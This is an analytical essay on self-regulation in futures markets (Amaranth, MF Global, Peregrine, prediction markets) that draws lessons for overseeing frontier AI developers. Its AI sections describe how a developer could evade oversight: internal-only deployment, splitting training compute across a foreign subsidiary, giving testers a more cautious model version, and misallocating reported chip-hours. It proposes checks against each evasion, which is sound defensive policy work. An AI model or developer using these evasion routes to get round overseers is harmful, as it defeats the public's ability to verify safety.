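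In early 2007, ICE voluntarily began sending the CFTC details of every trade each day, and NYMEX began requiring traders who wanted an exemption from its position limit in the final days of trading to disclose their large positions elsewhere. By June only two applicants had disclosed any such positions, and Senate staff suspected that traders might move to where disclosure was not required.

Congress partly closed the loophole in a 2008 farm bill. If a contract on an exempt electronic market played a significant part in setting prices, the market had to follow nine core principles for that contract, including ones on monitoring and on position limits or accountability. The CFTC applied this requirement to ICE's main gas contract in 2009. Dodd–Frank abolished the exemption a year later.

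This repair extended core principles to a market that had been outside them, which suggests that Congress did not blame the principles for the trouble. I think Congress was mostly right, because a detailed rulebook at NYMEX would not have revealed positions on ICE. But the loophole does not explain why NYMEX kept raising Amaranth's level. Senate staff concluded, with hindsight, that by the end of May the exchange had enough information from its own market to order Amaranth to reduce its positions. NYMEX may also have had a commercial reason to be patient, since a trader it turned away could trade on ICE and pay its fees there.

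### From discretion back to rules

The 2000 Act gave exchanges "reasonable discretion" over how to comply with the principles. In 2010 Congress kept the phrase but added the condition "Unless otherwise determined by the Commission by rule or regulation", which lets the CFTC make any particular method compulsory.

The CFTC used this power in 2012 to issue binding rules on matters including audit trails, automated surveillance and disciplinary panels. Exchanges objected that the flexible system had let them keep up with technology and had come through the financial crisis well, and that fixed rules would be expensive and would stop good practice from improving. The CFTC replied that it had looked for practices most exchanges already followed, and that clear rules would make duties more certain and easier to enforce. Where it found the objections convincing, it issued the proposed rule as guidance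 or an acceptable practice instead.

One reading of this history is that principles failed. NYMEX had a duty to prevent price distortion and ample power to act, but it used its discretion to let a dominant trader grow. Before Dodd–Frank, the CFTC (2009) was already seeking "stronger, more detailed core principles" for clearing houses. The other reading is that principles gave exchanges time to find out what worked before the CFTC wrote it down. The agency's reliance on common practice supports this reading, as does the crisis behind Dodd–Frank, which centred on swaps and mortgages, not futures exchanges. The exchanges' good record in the crisis supports principles less than they claimed, because daily margin and clearing houses probably protected them more than flexibility did.

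I find the second reading more convincing for most of the 2012 rules. But it doesn't fit the principle that mattered most in Amaranth's case, which still lets exchanges choose between position limits and accountability. The CFTC set federal limits for natural gas in 2020, but only for the last days of trading, and left earlier months to the exchanges. There are good reasons for this, since 12,000 contracts can be dangerous in a small market and harmless in a large one. Even so, the CFTC kept discretion that an exchange had used badly, while writing binding rules mainly where exchanges already agreed.

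Rules can also outlast their usefulness. Selig complained in April 2026 that swap-trading platforms had to offer a type of order book that traders had shown little interest in for more than a decade. CFTC staff had promised not to enforce the requirement. They had done the same with a 2013 rule on reporting who owns and controls trading accounts, which the industry had twice petitioned to change. An agency that depends on such promises has in effect gone back to discretion, with less public debate than rulemaking involves.

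Britain tried broad principles without an industry body between the regulator and firms. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance until 2013, had eleven short principles for firms alongside many detailed rules, and in 2007 it promised to rely more on the principles. That September depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had depended on short-term borrowing. The FSA's internal auditors found in 2008 that it had assigned too few people to the bank and had not made proper use of what it knew about the risks. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The auditors' findings point instead to too little supervision by the FSA, when broad duties need more supervision than detailed ones.

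### Where AI developers could move activity out of sight

Amaranth could comply with NYMEX's order and, without hiding anything from the exchange, keep trading where the order did not apply. A frontier developer could similarly move its activity outside the rules in at least three ways, depending on what the law covered.

If duties began only when a developer released a model to the public, the developer could avoid them by keeping the model for internal use. Its staff could have the model write code and run experiments for months, which would give the company much of the model's benefit. This would be harder to discover than Amaranth's trading. Investigators could later match ICE's records with NYMEX's, but only the developer would have records of what its unreleased model did.

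If duties applied only to an American company, it could avoid them by moving work to a foreign subsidiary. Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The parent company uses 6 × 10²⁵ in the United States, then sends the partly trained model to a subsidiary abroad, which uses another 6 × 10²⁵. Neither company crosses the threshold, but the finished model is 20 per cent over it. To prevent this, the law would have to count all the computing used to train a model, across every company in the group and every country. NYMEX needed a similar total of Amaranth's positions across exchanges but had no power to get it.

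Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, no later order can withdraw the model, and users may retrain it to remove its safeguards. Any duty to test such a model therefore has to apply before publication. The duty should stay with whoever trained the model, because a developer might give the weights to a small partner to publish.

A threshold based on computing power would trigger closer review, much as an accountability level does. The overseer would need some freedom to adjust it, because a large model may be harmless and a small one dangerous. But NYMEX's staff repeatedly raised Amaranth's level without needing outside approval. An industry body that wanted to exempt a developer or raise the developer's threshold could be required to notify the supervising agency, give reasons and let the exemption expire after a few months.

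### Duties to write before good practice exists

Principles are attractive for frontier AI because developers and researchers do not yet agree on how to show that a model is safe. But a principle is useful only if an overseer can recognise a breach. The duty to "prevent manipulation" was hard to enforce even after a century of corners and court cases. A duty to "prevent catastrophic harm" from AI would be harder to enforce, because a developer and its overseer could disagree about almost every decision until the harm occurred.

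Some duties would be enforceable now, even though nobody knows the best way to carry them out:

- Know where every copy of an unpublished frontier model is running, including inside the company and its subsidiaries. An overseer could ask for the list without notice and check it against data-centre records.
- Be able to stop any of those copies quickly. A drill would show whether the developer can.
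- Tell the overseer promptly about serious incidents. An incident that comes to light through a leak or a lawsuit would prove a breach.
- Give outside testers the model that the company actually uses or plans to release. Comparing the two would expose a substitution.

Each developer could meet these duties in its own way at first. The overseer could then publish the methods that worked as acceptable practices, and later make some of them compulsory. It should not wait until a practice is common before requiring it, as the CFTC tends to do. Dozens of firms have run futures exchanges, so one of them could not hold back the rest. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and two or three could keep an expensive safeguard from becoming common by not adopting it. The overseer would need the power to require a safeguard that only one developer uses, if tests or an accident at another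 company showed that it worked.

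## MF Global and Peregrine: customer money the self-regulators did not miss

A futures broker must hold at least as much money in its customers' accounts as it owes those customers, so an examiner who knows both amounts can detect a breach by subtraction. MF Global broke this rule in October 2011 while examiners were in its offices. Peregrine Financial Group, which collapsed in July 2012, had been breaking it for nearly twenty years. In both cases the examiners relied on figures that had come through the broker.

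### Segregation and the lead examiner

Segregation means keeping customers' money separate from the broker's own. It also means that a broker may not use that money to support its own trading, as CFTC commissioner O'Malia (2011) reminded the public in *Statement on MF Global* two weeks after the firm failed. Duffy (2011), executive chairman of CME Group, gave Congress the figures in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. MF Global should have held about $5.5 billion for its customers. About $2.7 billion of that was at clearing houses as margin and stayed safe. The missing money came from the rest, which MF Global alone controlled.

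Brokers also keep some of their own money in the customer accounts at their banks as a cushion, and they may withdraw it. If a broker owes customers $1,000 million and the accounts hold $1,020 million, it may withdraw $20 million. If it withdraws $50 million, it is using $30 million of its customers' money, even if it intends to return it by evening. In 2011 brokers had to report their close-of-business balances by noon the next day, so the reports would not show money withdrawn in the morning and returned that afternoon.

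The rules were looser for customers who traded on foreign exchanges. A formula called the Alternative Method let a broker set aside less than it owed them and use the rest itself.

CFTC rules require the exchanges and the NFA to examine their member brokers. A large broker may belong to several of these bodies, so they give each broker one lead examiner, which shares its results with the others. This spares brokers from answering the same questions several times, but if the lead examiner makes a mistake, the others will probably repeat it. The Joint Audit Committee, on which the exchanges and the NFA sit, sets the examination procedures. CME was the lead examiner for MF Global, and the NFA was the lead examiner for Peregrine.

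CME examined each of its brokers every 9 to 15 months. Its last full examination of MF Global covered the books as of 31 January 2011 and finished that August. Duffy said CME had required some changes to how the firm invested customers' money and otherwise found only minor problems.

### MF Global's last week

Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs and governor of New Jersey, took over MF Global in 2010 and tried to turn it into an investment bank. The firm bought European government bonds with borrowed money, and by the following spring it held $6.3 billion of them. As fears about European debt grew, it had to post more and more margin.

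FINRA, which oversaw the securities side of the business, had asked in September 2010 whether MF Global owned such bonds. The firm said no, although it already had at least $1.5 billion of them. The House Financial Services Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (2012) found that FINRA learned the truth the next spring, after it noticed an unusually large monthly loss in the firm's accounts. FINRA then demanded more capital, and Corzine argued against this in person at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the SEC's staff agreed with FINRA. Here a self-regulator found a problem in its own data and stood firm against a prominent member, but nobody told the CFTC, which heard about the demand in late August from MF Global itself.

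On Monday 24 October the rating agency Moody's cut MF Global's credit rating to just above junk. The next day the firm announced a quarterly loss of $191.6 million, and customers and lenders began to pull out. By Wednesday its internal records showed only $21.5 million of its own money left in the customer accounts. That day Edith O'Brien, the assistant treasurer, authorised transfers of $615 million out of them. Staff expected money withdrawn this way to come back by the end of the day, according to the Office of James W. Giddens (2012), the trustee who handled the bankruptcy. Some of it did not, and the accounts were short from that evening on.

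On Thursday CME sent two auditors to the Chicago office without warning. They asked MF Global for documents to check Wednesday's report, which showed a surplus, against the firm's ledger and outside records. By the time they left on Friday evening, they had found only what Duffy called "immaterial discrepancies".

By then the shortfall in customer funds was growing. On Friday O'Brien moved $200 million from a customer account to one of the firm's own accounts, then sent $175 million of it to London to cover an overdraft at JPMorgan. JPMorgan held the accounts, so it could see both transfers. Its chief risk officer asked Corzine to confirm that the money did not belong to customers, and the bank sent a letter for O'Brien to sign. JPMorgan narrowed the wording twice at MF Global's request, but nobody ever signed the letter.

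The employees preparing Thursday's report, meanwhile, had found more than $300 million missing. An accountant in O'Brien's department told them, wrongly as it turned out, that the cause was five incorrectly recorded transactions worth $540 million. They added $540 million by hand and filed a report showing a surplus without waiting for supporting documents.

| Close of business | What MF Global reported | What the trustee later found |
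|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 26 October | $116 million surplus | $298 million missing |
| Thursday 27 October | About $200 million surplus | $413 million missing |

On Saturday a draft of Friday's report showed more than $900 million missing, and the firm kept this from its regulators. CFTC staff saw a draft on Sunday afternoon and told CME, whose auditors returned. MF Global blamed an accounting error, and everyone looked for the error until about 2 a.m. on Monday, when the firm admitted that the money was gone. It filed for bankruptcy that day.

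The trustee found that the accounts were already short on Wednesday, the day whose figures CME's auditors were checking. This contradicts CME Group (2011), which said at first that the transfers seemed to have happened after the auditors finished their work. Duffy's defence that MF Global had disguised the transfers from every regulator is partly fair, because the firm's reports were false. But the true figure for Wednesday was $414 million below the reported one, and the auditors might have discovered this before O'Brien moved another $200 million on Friday if they had obtained closing balances directly from the banks.

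The total shortfall was about $1.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The MF Global Bankruptcy, Missing Customer Funds, and Proposals for Reform*. About $900 million was missing from American accounts. The other $700 million was for trading on foreign exchanges, and the administrators of the firm's British affiliate held much of it. CME guaranteed up to $550 million so that the trustee could start paying customers before he finished his calculations. By June 2013 American futures customers had 89 per cent of their money back. The Office of James W. Giddens' *Trustee Giddens Achieves Milestone* (2014) announced final payments that April, bringing the total to $6.7 billion for more than 26,000 customers. They had by then recovered everything they were owed, some after waiting 29 months.

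A court also ordered the firm to pay a $100 million penalty, according to the CFTC's *Customers of MF Global Inc. to Begin Receiving Final Restitution Payments* (2014). The CFTC (2013) charged Corzine and O'Brien as well. Corzine settled in 2017, agreeing to pay $5 million and accept a lifetime ban from running a futures broker.

### Peregrine's post office box

MF Global misused its customers' money for a few days in a panic, while Russell Wasendorf Sr., the sole owner of Peregrine, stole from his customers for most of the firm's existence. He forged bank statements with Photoshop, Excel, scanners and ordinary office printers. In a signed statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*, he said the forgeries had begun nearly twenty years earlier.

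In a later lawsuit against U.S. Bank, which held the account, the CFTC said the account had contained about $15.7 million on average from May 2005, while Wasendorf reported a balance that eventually passed $200 million. During an NFA audit in July 2012, Peregrine claimed to hold more than $220 million of customers' money but had about $5.1 million, according to the CFTC (2012).

The NFA had tried to check the balance by posting forms to U.S. Bank, but the address was a post office box that Wasendorf controlled. Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds* reported that he filled in a false balance, forged a signature and posted the form back to the NFA.

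Peregrine's outside accountant fell for the same trick. The firm's own staff prepared her request and gave her the envelope, according to Finance Magnates' *US authorities ban PFG auditor permanently one year after firm failure*. The NFA could therefore take comfort from a clean audit, and the accountant from a clean regulatory record, even though both had been getting their answers from Wasendorf.

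The NFA may have missed a plainer warning. In early 2011 it received a reply showing less than $10 million in the account, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update*. A few days later it received a fax, apparently from the bank, showing more than $200 million. The newspaper relied on an unnamed source. If the report is right, someone at the NFA had two irreconcilable balances for the same account and needed only to call the bank on a number that had not come from Peregrine.

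After MF Global collapsed, the NFA told all brokers that future audits would use Confirmation.com, an online service used to confirm balances directly with banks, according to a presentation by the service's founder (Fox, 2012). Wasendorf resisted, and the NFA pressed him harder in the weeks before he gave in, according to Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012). On 9 July 2012 he attempted suicide and left a confession. The CFTC sued him and Peregrine the next day. A judge later sentenced him to 50 years in prison and ordered him to repay $215.5 million, but he had spent much of the money, and his customers recovered only part of their losses.

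Wasendorf said he had learned to forge online bank statements too, so the problem was not confined to paper. The new system caught him because the bank's answer reached the NFA without passing through him. A telephone call or a visit to the branch could have caught him the same way at any time since the 1990s.

### The independent review

In August 2012 a committee of the NFA's public directors hired Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm, to find out why the audits had failed. The firm reviewed more than 190,000 documents from 1995 to 2012 and interviewed 32 people, including Wasendorf.

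The review was fairly favourable to the auditors. The National Futures Association (2013), summarising the findings when it adopted the recommendations, said the auditors had worked competently and "dutifully implemented the appropriate modules" that the Joint Audit Committee required, and Wasendorf had deceived them with convincing forgeries. The review also found that no customer had complained and nobody had tried to blow the whistle. Fox disagrees, citing in his presentation a letter from a worried client and an anonymous tip in 2009 asking the NFA to check Peregrine's bank information. He was selling the remedy, so his account calls for caution, but a tip that specific should be easy to confirm or rule out.

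The criticisms were more useful than the verdict. Finberg (2013), in *NFA Responds to Forex Magnates About BRG Report*, quoted passages about inexperienced auditors, uneven training after earlier scandals and too little attention to brokers' internal controls. The review made 21 recommendations, and the NFA's board accepted all of them. They included:

- better hiring, training and supervision, with more emphasis on professional scepticism;
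- more testing of brokers' internal controls;
- checks on whether a broker's outside auditor is qualified for the job;
- checks on where a broker's new capital comes from, since an owner could steal customers' money and pay it back in as his own.

Competent auditors could miss a $200 million shortfall because their procedures specified an action rather than a result. An auditor completed the step by mailing a confirmation form and receiving a signed reply. If the step had been to find out from the bank how much the account held, the auditor would have had to ask who had supplied the address on the form. Core principles are supposed to correct this weakness of exact rules, which in this case was in the self-regulators' own instructions to their staff.

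### The repairs

The most important reform after Peregrine is that the NFA and CME now receive daily balances directly from all the banks that hold segregated money. A computer compares these with the brokers' daily reports and sends an alert if they differ materially. The CFTC also required banks to let regulators view customer accounts directly.

Other changes respond to what happened at MF Global. A senior executive must approve in writing any withdrawal of more than a quarter of the broker's cushion, and the broker must notify its regulators at once. Brokers can no longer use the Alternative Method. The CFTC's *Semiannual Report of the Office of the Inspector General* (2013) also lists tighter limits on how brokers invest customers' money and a ban on using that money in deals between affiliates.

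The daily comparison checks the broker's reported balances against bank records, but it relies on the broker's own calculation of what it owes customers. If a broker owes customers $1,000 million, reports that it owes $950 million, and has $960 million in the bank, the balances will match and the broker will appear to have a $10 million surplus when it is actually $40 million short. An examiner can catch this by writing to a sample of customers and asking what their statements say, but this is slower and happens less often.

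There is little evidence that the repairs work. No comparable loss at an American futures broker seems to have come to light since 2012, but Peregrine's losses also stayed hidden for nearly twenty years. The CFTC does enforce the reporting rules over small matters. Lofchie's *CFTC Settles Charges against FCM for Custody and Reporting Violations* describes a broker that was penalized for failing to immediately report a shortfall in March 2014 caused by a clerical error. The CFTC Office of the Inspector General (2020) judged that the agency's oversight of the NFA's broker examinations "appears adequate". Neither the case nor the review shows whether the system would catch a determined thief. A better test would be to feed it false balances, as GAO proposed for the exchanges' trading software in 1989, and count the alerts.

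The CFTC has also tried to relax its requirement that self-regulators hire an outside expert to evaluate how they examine brokers. Its *Financial Surveillance Examination Program Requirements for Self-Regulatory Organizations* proposed limiting that evaluation to the written examination standards. An expert who read only the standards would learn little about whether auditors were inexperienced or too trusting, which were among the main criticisms after Peregrine.

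### Would a government examiner have done better?

CME had a commercial relationship with MF Global, which brought trades to its exchanges, so a public examiner might have been tougher. Duffy (2012) urged senators to keep examination by exchanges and clearing houses despite one firm's misconduct. He had an obvious interest in keeping it, but the record of the government agencies gives his position some support.

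Wasendorf sent his false reports to the CFTC as well as the NFA, and the CFTC believed them too. At MF Global, to their credit, the agency's staff were the first regulators to see the $900 million shortfall. But on the Friday evening an employee of the firm had given the CFTC three computer discs of customer account data, which the agency did not fully examine at the time. When it later reviewed the firm's records, including the discs, it found that money had been missing since Wednesday.

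The CFTC Office of the Inspector General found that the agency's own broker examinations had no manuals, did not have to meet any audit standard and received no peer review. CME's examinations at least followed common written procedures. During MF Global's final week, several regulators sent the firm duplicate requests for information and gave it conflicting instructions. The SEC told it not to move $220 million out of a reserve for its securities customers without permission, and the CFTC then pressed it to use the money for futures customers. The SEC's chairman wrote that this was "unacceptable".

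Randy Neugebauer, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, thought the existing rules were sufficient and said "we needed regulators doing their job" (Agri-Pulse, *House report outlines MF Global collapse*, 2012). His argument is persuasive for MF Global's last week, but it doesn't explain Peregrine, where the auditors did the job set out for them. A federal examiner who sent the same form to the same address would have received the same forgery. Public examiners might have had less reason to be lenient, but there is little sign that leniency was the problem at either firm. Capture is hard to rule out, but both failures look more like weak checking, and the NFA fixed much of that without a new law.

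JPMorgan, which was neither a self-regulator nor a government agency, came closest to discovering the truth in time. It asked the right question because it could see the transfers, but it then accepted oral assurances, perhaps because the payment had cleared an overdraft that MF Global owed it. An outside party that holds evidence may have its own reasons not to pursue it, so an overseer should collect the data routinely instead of waiting for that party to raise the alarm.

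### What an AI overseer could learn from someone else

An overseer of frontier developers could apply the same method by getting a third party's own records through a channel the developer does not control and comparing them with what the developer reported. Computing power suits this method best, because cloud providers already meter it to bill customers.

Suppose a developer reports using 40 million chip-hours for training in a quarter and another 50 million to serve customers. If its cloud providers report renting it 100 million, the developer has to explain the other 10 million. This comparison would expose a large undeclared training run, but it has the same gap as the daily bank balances. The providers know the total, but the developer mostly supplies the split between training and serving customers, and it could hide a training run by overstating the chip-hours used to serve customers.

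The electricity company could provide a rougher check on a developer that owns its data centres. Ten thousand chips that each draw one kilowatt, including cooling, use 7,200 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. A meter reading far above what the declared work needs would justify a visit. But some data centres generate their own power, and a meter cannot show what the chips were doing.

The overseer's own tests would be a second source, provided it knew which model it was testing. A developer could give the overseer a special connection to a more cautious version of the model, the equivalent of Wasendorf's post office box. If the model had been released, the overseer could buy access under another name and compare the answers. An unreleased model has no ordinary customers to imitate, so inspectors would have to run the tests on the machines where the company's own staff use it.

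Employees could report problems that meters do not record. In July 2011, Christine Serwinski, MF Global's finance chief for North America, told her superiors that she objected to using customers' money to finance the securities business. CFO magazine reported that she expressed similar concerns in emails to colleagues. A confidential line to CME or the CFTC might have alerted examiners three months before the collapse. The Dodd–Frank Act had created rewards for people who report violations to the CFTC, and Congress could offer the same to AI developers' staff. But employees can report only what they know. Wasendorf kept the mail from Peregrine's bank to himself, and a developer could confine a worrying test result to a few loyal people.

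Some facts, including the internal use of unreleased models, abandoned tests and managers' decisions about test results, have no independent source. An outside auditor adds little if it works from the developer's own records, as Peregrine's accountant did. The overseer could check these facts through surprise inspections and treat everything else the developer told it as unconfirmed. It would then give less weight to a passed safety test if nobody outside the company had repeated it.

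It could also make a named executive sign for such facts. The House subcommittee wanted Congress to consider making officers and directors personally liable when they sign a broker's financial statements or authorise transfers that leave customers short. A missing signature can also serve as a warning. O'Brien never signed the JPMorgan letter, and that was the best warning anyone outside MF Global received that Friday. If a developer's head of safety had to certify each month that no serious incident had gone unreported, a missing signature could trigger an inspection the same day. This would not catch someone willing to sign false statements, as Wasendorf did for years.

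## Prediction markets: launching products on the exchange's own word

Since 2000, an exchange has been able to launch a new futures product simply by signing a written statement that the contract complies with the law. Trading can open the next business day. Exchanges now use this procedure, called self-certification, for bets on elections, football games and what a chief executive will say on a conference call.

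Lawyers call these bets event contracts, and a platform that specialises in them is a prediction market. A typical contract pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents for "Yes" implies a chance of about 60 per cent. The buyer of "Yes" pays 60 cents and the buyer of "No" pays 40. Together they put up the full dollar at the start, so neither can owe more later.

### From filing to trading

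Before 2000 an exchange had to show the CFTC that each new futures contract would not be contrary to the public interest. It can still ask for approval, but it can also certify the contract itself:

1. It writes the terms, including what source will decide the result.
2. It sends the CFTC those terms, the planned launch date, a short explanation of how the contract complies with the core principles, and the certification.
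3. It opens trading as early as the business day after the CFTC receives the filing.

One core principle allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and the exchange is the first to judge whether a contract qualifies. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed in June, describes the agency's authority to stop a self-certified contract as limited. The agency can suspend the listing while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or considers a petition to change the contract's terms. It can also bring an enforcement case afterwards.

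In 2010 Congress added a special rule for event contracts. The CFTC may ban those that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The agency has now approved a timetable for such reviews, which EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* reported on 4 December 2026:

| Deadline | Step |
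|---|---|
| Within 10 days of listing | The CFTC opens a review |
| Day 15 | It gives the exchange its concerns in writing |
| Day 30 | The exchange may reply and offer changes or safeguards |
| Day 60 | The head of market oversight may recommend a ban or other outcome |
| Day 70 | The exchange may reply again |
| Day 90 | The commission may issue a final order |

If the CFTC issues no order, the contract may stay on the market. The CFTC can ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review, but the agency says no statute requires the exchange to agree.

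Many contracts will expire before this process ends. A contract on a match eight days away could pay out before the CFTC had to open a review. The process is therefore more useful for stopping an exchange from listing the same type of contract again than for stopping any particular contract.

### How sports contracts arrived

The CFTC has used the special rule to ban event contracts twice. In 2012 it barred the exchange Nadex from listing contracts on that year's elections. In 2023 it barred Kalshi, a New York prediction market, from listing contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. Between the two bans, the exchange ErisX certified contracts on National Football League games. It proposed to sell them only to firms with a commercial connection to the games, such as sportsbooks wanting to hedge. CFTC staff drafted an order to ban the contracts, and ErisX withdrew them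 in March 2021, one day before the review period ended.

Kalshi sued the CFTC, which had argued that election contracts involved gaming because buying one meant staking money on a contest. In September 2024 Jia Cobb, a federal judge in Washington, rejected this argument. She held that a contract involves gaming only if its underlying event does, and that an election is not a game. The CFTC appealed but dropped the appeal in May 2025, under new leadership.

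On that reasoning, a football game does involve gaming, so the CFTC still had a strong basis for reviewing sports contracts. In January 2025 it opened a review of sports championship contracts from Nadex, an exchange by then owned by the crypto company Crypto.com. Nadex refused to suspend trading, and the CFTC never issued a ban. By June 2026 the agency's current leadership had opened no reviews under the special rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

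Exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, then 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025. Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion that year, and sport reportedly makes up more than 85 per cent of Kalshi's volume. Self-certification let this business grow to national size before any official had decided whether it was in the public interest.

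### The states and the new rules

State gaming authorities regard sports contracts as gambling and have tried to regulate them. The exchanges reply that event contracts are swaps and that Congress gave the CFTC exclusive authority over swaps traded on its registered exchanges. Selig, the CFTC's chairman, has sided with the exchanges, and the agency has sued states. Courts have ruled both ways. A Massachusetts judge ruled against Kalshi in January 2026, but a federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted the CFTC's exclusive authority later that year.

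The broad legal definition of a swap complicates the CFTC's own position. It includes a payment that depends on an event with a potential economic consequence, which could describe an ordinary casino bet. The public may trade swaps only on a registered exchange, so every state-licensed sportsbook might be breaking federal law. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, reported that in October 2026 the agency took licensed sportsbooks out of the definition and proposed to write event contracts into it. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* described the aim as putting prediction markets outside state authority.

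In its June proposal, the CFTC had already set out which sports contracts it would probably accept. It favoured contracts on who wins, especially in sports whose governing bodies police cheating. It was against contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, single plays or pitches, and games below college level. Gaming companies and financial interests fiercely opposed the proposal, according to Marquez (2026), in *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue*.

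Blanche Lincoln, the former senator who wrote the special rule, told the Senate in 2010 that contracts on events like the Super Bowl "would be used solely for gambling". In April 2026 she wrote to the CFTC on behalf of her consulting firm, Lincoln Policy Group, and cited the Super Bowl as an example of an event with "strong commercial value". She may have changed her mind as the markets developed, since the game affects hotels and advertisers. But a principle that depends on the "public interest" can support either view, and the CFTC changed its view when its leadership changed.

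### Who caught the cheats

In most futures markets a trader may use private knowledge of his own business. A farmer who knows that his crop has failed can sell or buy futures before anyone else finds out. Event contracts make this tolerance harder to defend, because one person may know the answer for certain or be able to choose it. Kalshi's rules prohibit trading by people in that position. These were the best-known cases by the spring of 2026:

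| Conduct | Who noticed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate for governor of California bet about $200 on his own candidacy on Kalshi in 2025 | Kalshi, after he posted about it online | $2,246 and a five-year ban |
| A video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast bet about $4,000 on Kalshi contracts about the channel in 2025 | Kalshi's surveillance, because he kept winning unlikely bets | $20,398 and a two-year suspension |
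| Three candidates for Congress bet on their own races on Kalshi | Kalshi | Penalties from about $540 to $6,200 and five-year bans, announced in April 2026 |
| A US soldier allegedly used classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on Polymarket's offshore market | Other users and journalists spotted the bets; Polymarket said it had alerted the Justice Department | Criminal charges and a CFTC lawsuit in April 2026 over alleged profits of more than $400,000 |

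Kalshi's record here is better than the Chicago Board of Trade's in 1989. It identified the editor from its own data and punished people whose bets were small enough that it could have ignored them. The CFTC's enforcement staff publicised the first two cases as examples of what exchanges should do.

The penalties were still modest. The editor had to give up his profit of about $5,398 and pay another $15,000. Leaving the suspension aside, a penalty that size deters a cheat only if he thinks his chance of getting caught is better than one in four. Someone who makes a run of unlikely winning bets from an account in his own name might plausibly think so, but someone who passes the information to a friend, or makes one large bet and stops, is much less likely to.

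The amounts also suggest that Kalshi was catching careless people. A candidate who posts about his own bet is easy to catch. The largest alleged profit came from an offshore market that had not self-certified the contract with the CFTC, so it is stronger evidence about the limits of American jurisdiction than about self-certification.

Catching these traders does not settle whether the exchanges should have listed the contracts. The soldier could exploit what he allegedly knew, but most traders would find it difficult to manipulate a bet on Maduro's removal. A contract on what somebody will say is easy for the speaker to manipulate. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words. Bettors on Kalshi and Polymarket had staked tens of thousands of dollars on whether he would say them. There is no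 evidence that Armstrong traded, but he decided the result in a few seconds, for fun. It is hard to see how an exchange could have certified that contract as not readily susceptible to manipulation.

Contracts on single plays have the same weakness. In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged two Cleveland baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches for gamblers. The gamblers used sportsbooks, but a pitcher could do the same for someone trading on an exchange. The CFTC's objection to such contracts in June 2026 was therefore sensible, but exchanges had already been listing sports contracts for about 18 months. An advisory earlier that year had also addressed contracts open to manipulation, according to *Game Plan or Game Changer*, a commentary by the law firm Katten.

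The CFTC may soon test the filing duty itself. EconoTimes, citing Politico, reported that in November 2026 the agency was examining whether Kalshi had properly notified it of some contracts, and that charges could come soon. Kalshi said the agency had flagged submissions about weather. If an exchange can launch a product on its own word, the agency relies mainly on the exchange's filing, so a late or incomplete filing is serious even when no customer loses money.

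### A small agency behind a fast market

The CFTC's full-time staff fell from about 700 in the autumn of 2024 to about 550 a year later, according to its inspector general. Selig, the only sitting commissioner, told an industry conference in March 2026 that the agency had about a dozen job openings, with more to come. *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Shaw, 2026) quotes a New York Times investigation that blamed industry-connected officials for having "shrunk its work force" and "purged career officials".

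Staff shortages do not fully explain the absence of reviews. The 1,600 event contracts of 2025 average six or seven per working day, so about seven people could have reviewed them all if each contract took one person a day. Some filings are templates that an exchange reuses for many events, and these might take longer, but the agency could have looked carefully at the riskiest few dozen. Selig has given another reason, that the CFTC is "not a merit-based regulator" and does not decide what people should be able to trade. However, Congress did ask it to decide this for five kinds of event contract, or at least allowed it to.

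A shortage of staff matters more once trading has started, when somebody has to look for suspicious patterns across several exchanges. The CFTC was slow to decide what data it needed for this. Selig listed fifteen letters since 2017, nine of them from 2025, in which staff had excused firms from some reporting and record-keeping rules. In November 2026 the agency replaced these letters with a rule for fully collateralised contracts, in which both sides pay in full at the start, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and the new reporting begins on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). By then prediction markets will have been trading at a rate of billions of dollars a year for at least two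 years.

These markets may also lack a layer of supervision that older futures markets have. Customers can often trade directly with the exchange, so there is no broker for the NFA to examine. Selig acknowledged in March that this could remove protections for customers. He also raised the industry's concern that one corporate group may own the exchange, the clearing house, a broker and a firm that trades with customers. An exchange in such a group might have to investigate its own affiliate.

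Delegation is supposed to let a small agency supervise a large industry, and it probably does for routine products. But self-certification removes the check before launch, so the agency has to check products afterwards. A small agency can do that if exchanges expect it to occasionally punish one of them. Exchanges have had little reason to expect this since the CFTC lost to Kalshi in 2024 and then let Nadex ignore its request in 2025. The CFTC is also trying to exclude state regulators, who would otherwise provide a second check.

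Shaw mainly objects that the June proposal would treat a failure to review a contract as approval, which could make it harder for a later commission to act. The final timetable does let a contract continue if the agency issues no order. This gives the exchange certainty, and a business cannot plan around a regulator that might object at any time. But the deadline applies whether the commission has examined the contract and found nothing wrong or has been too busy to examine it. Selig has said he wants rules that future administrations cannot get around through enforcement and staff discretion.

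### The case for experiment

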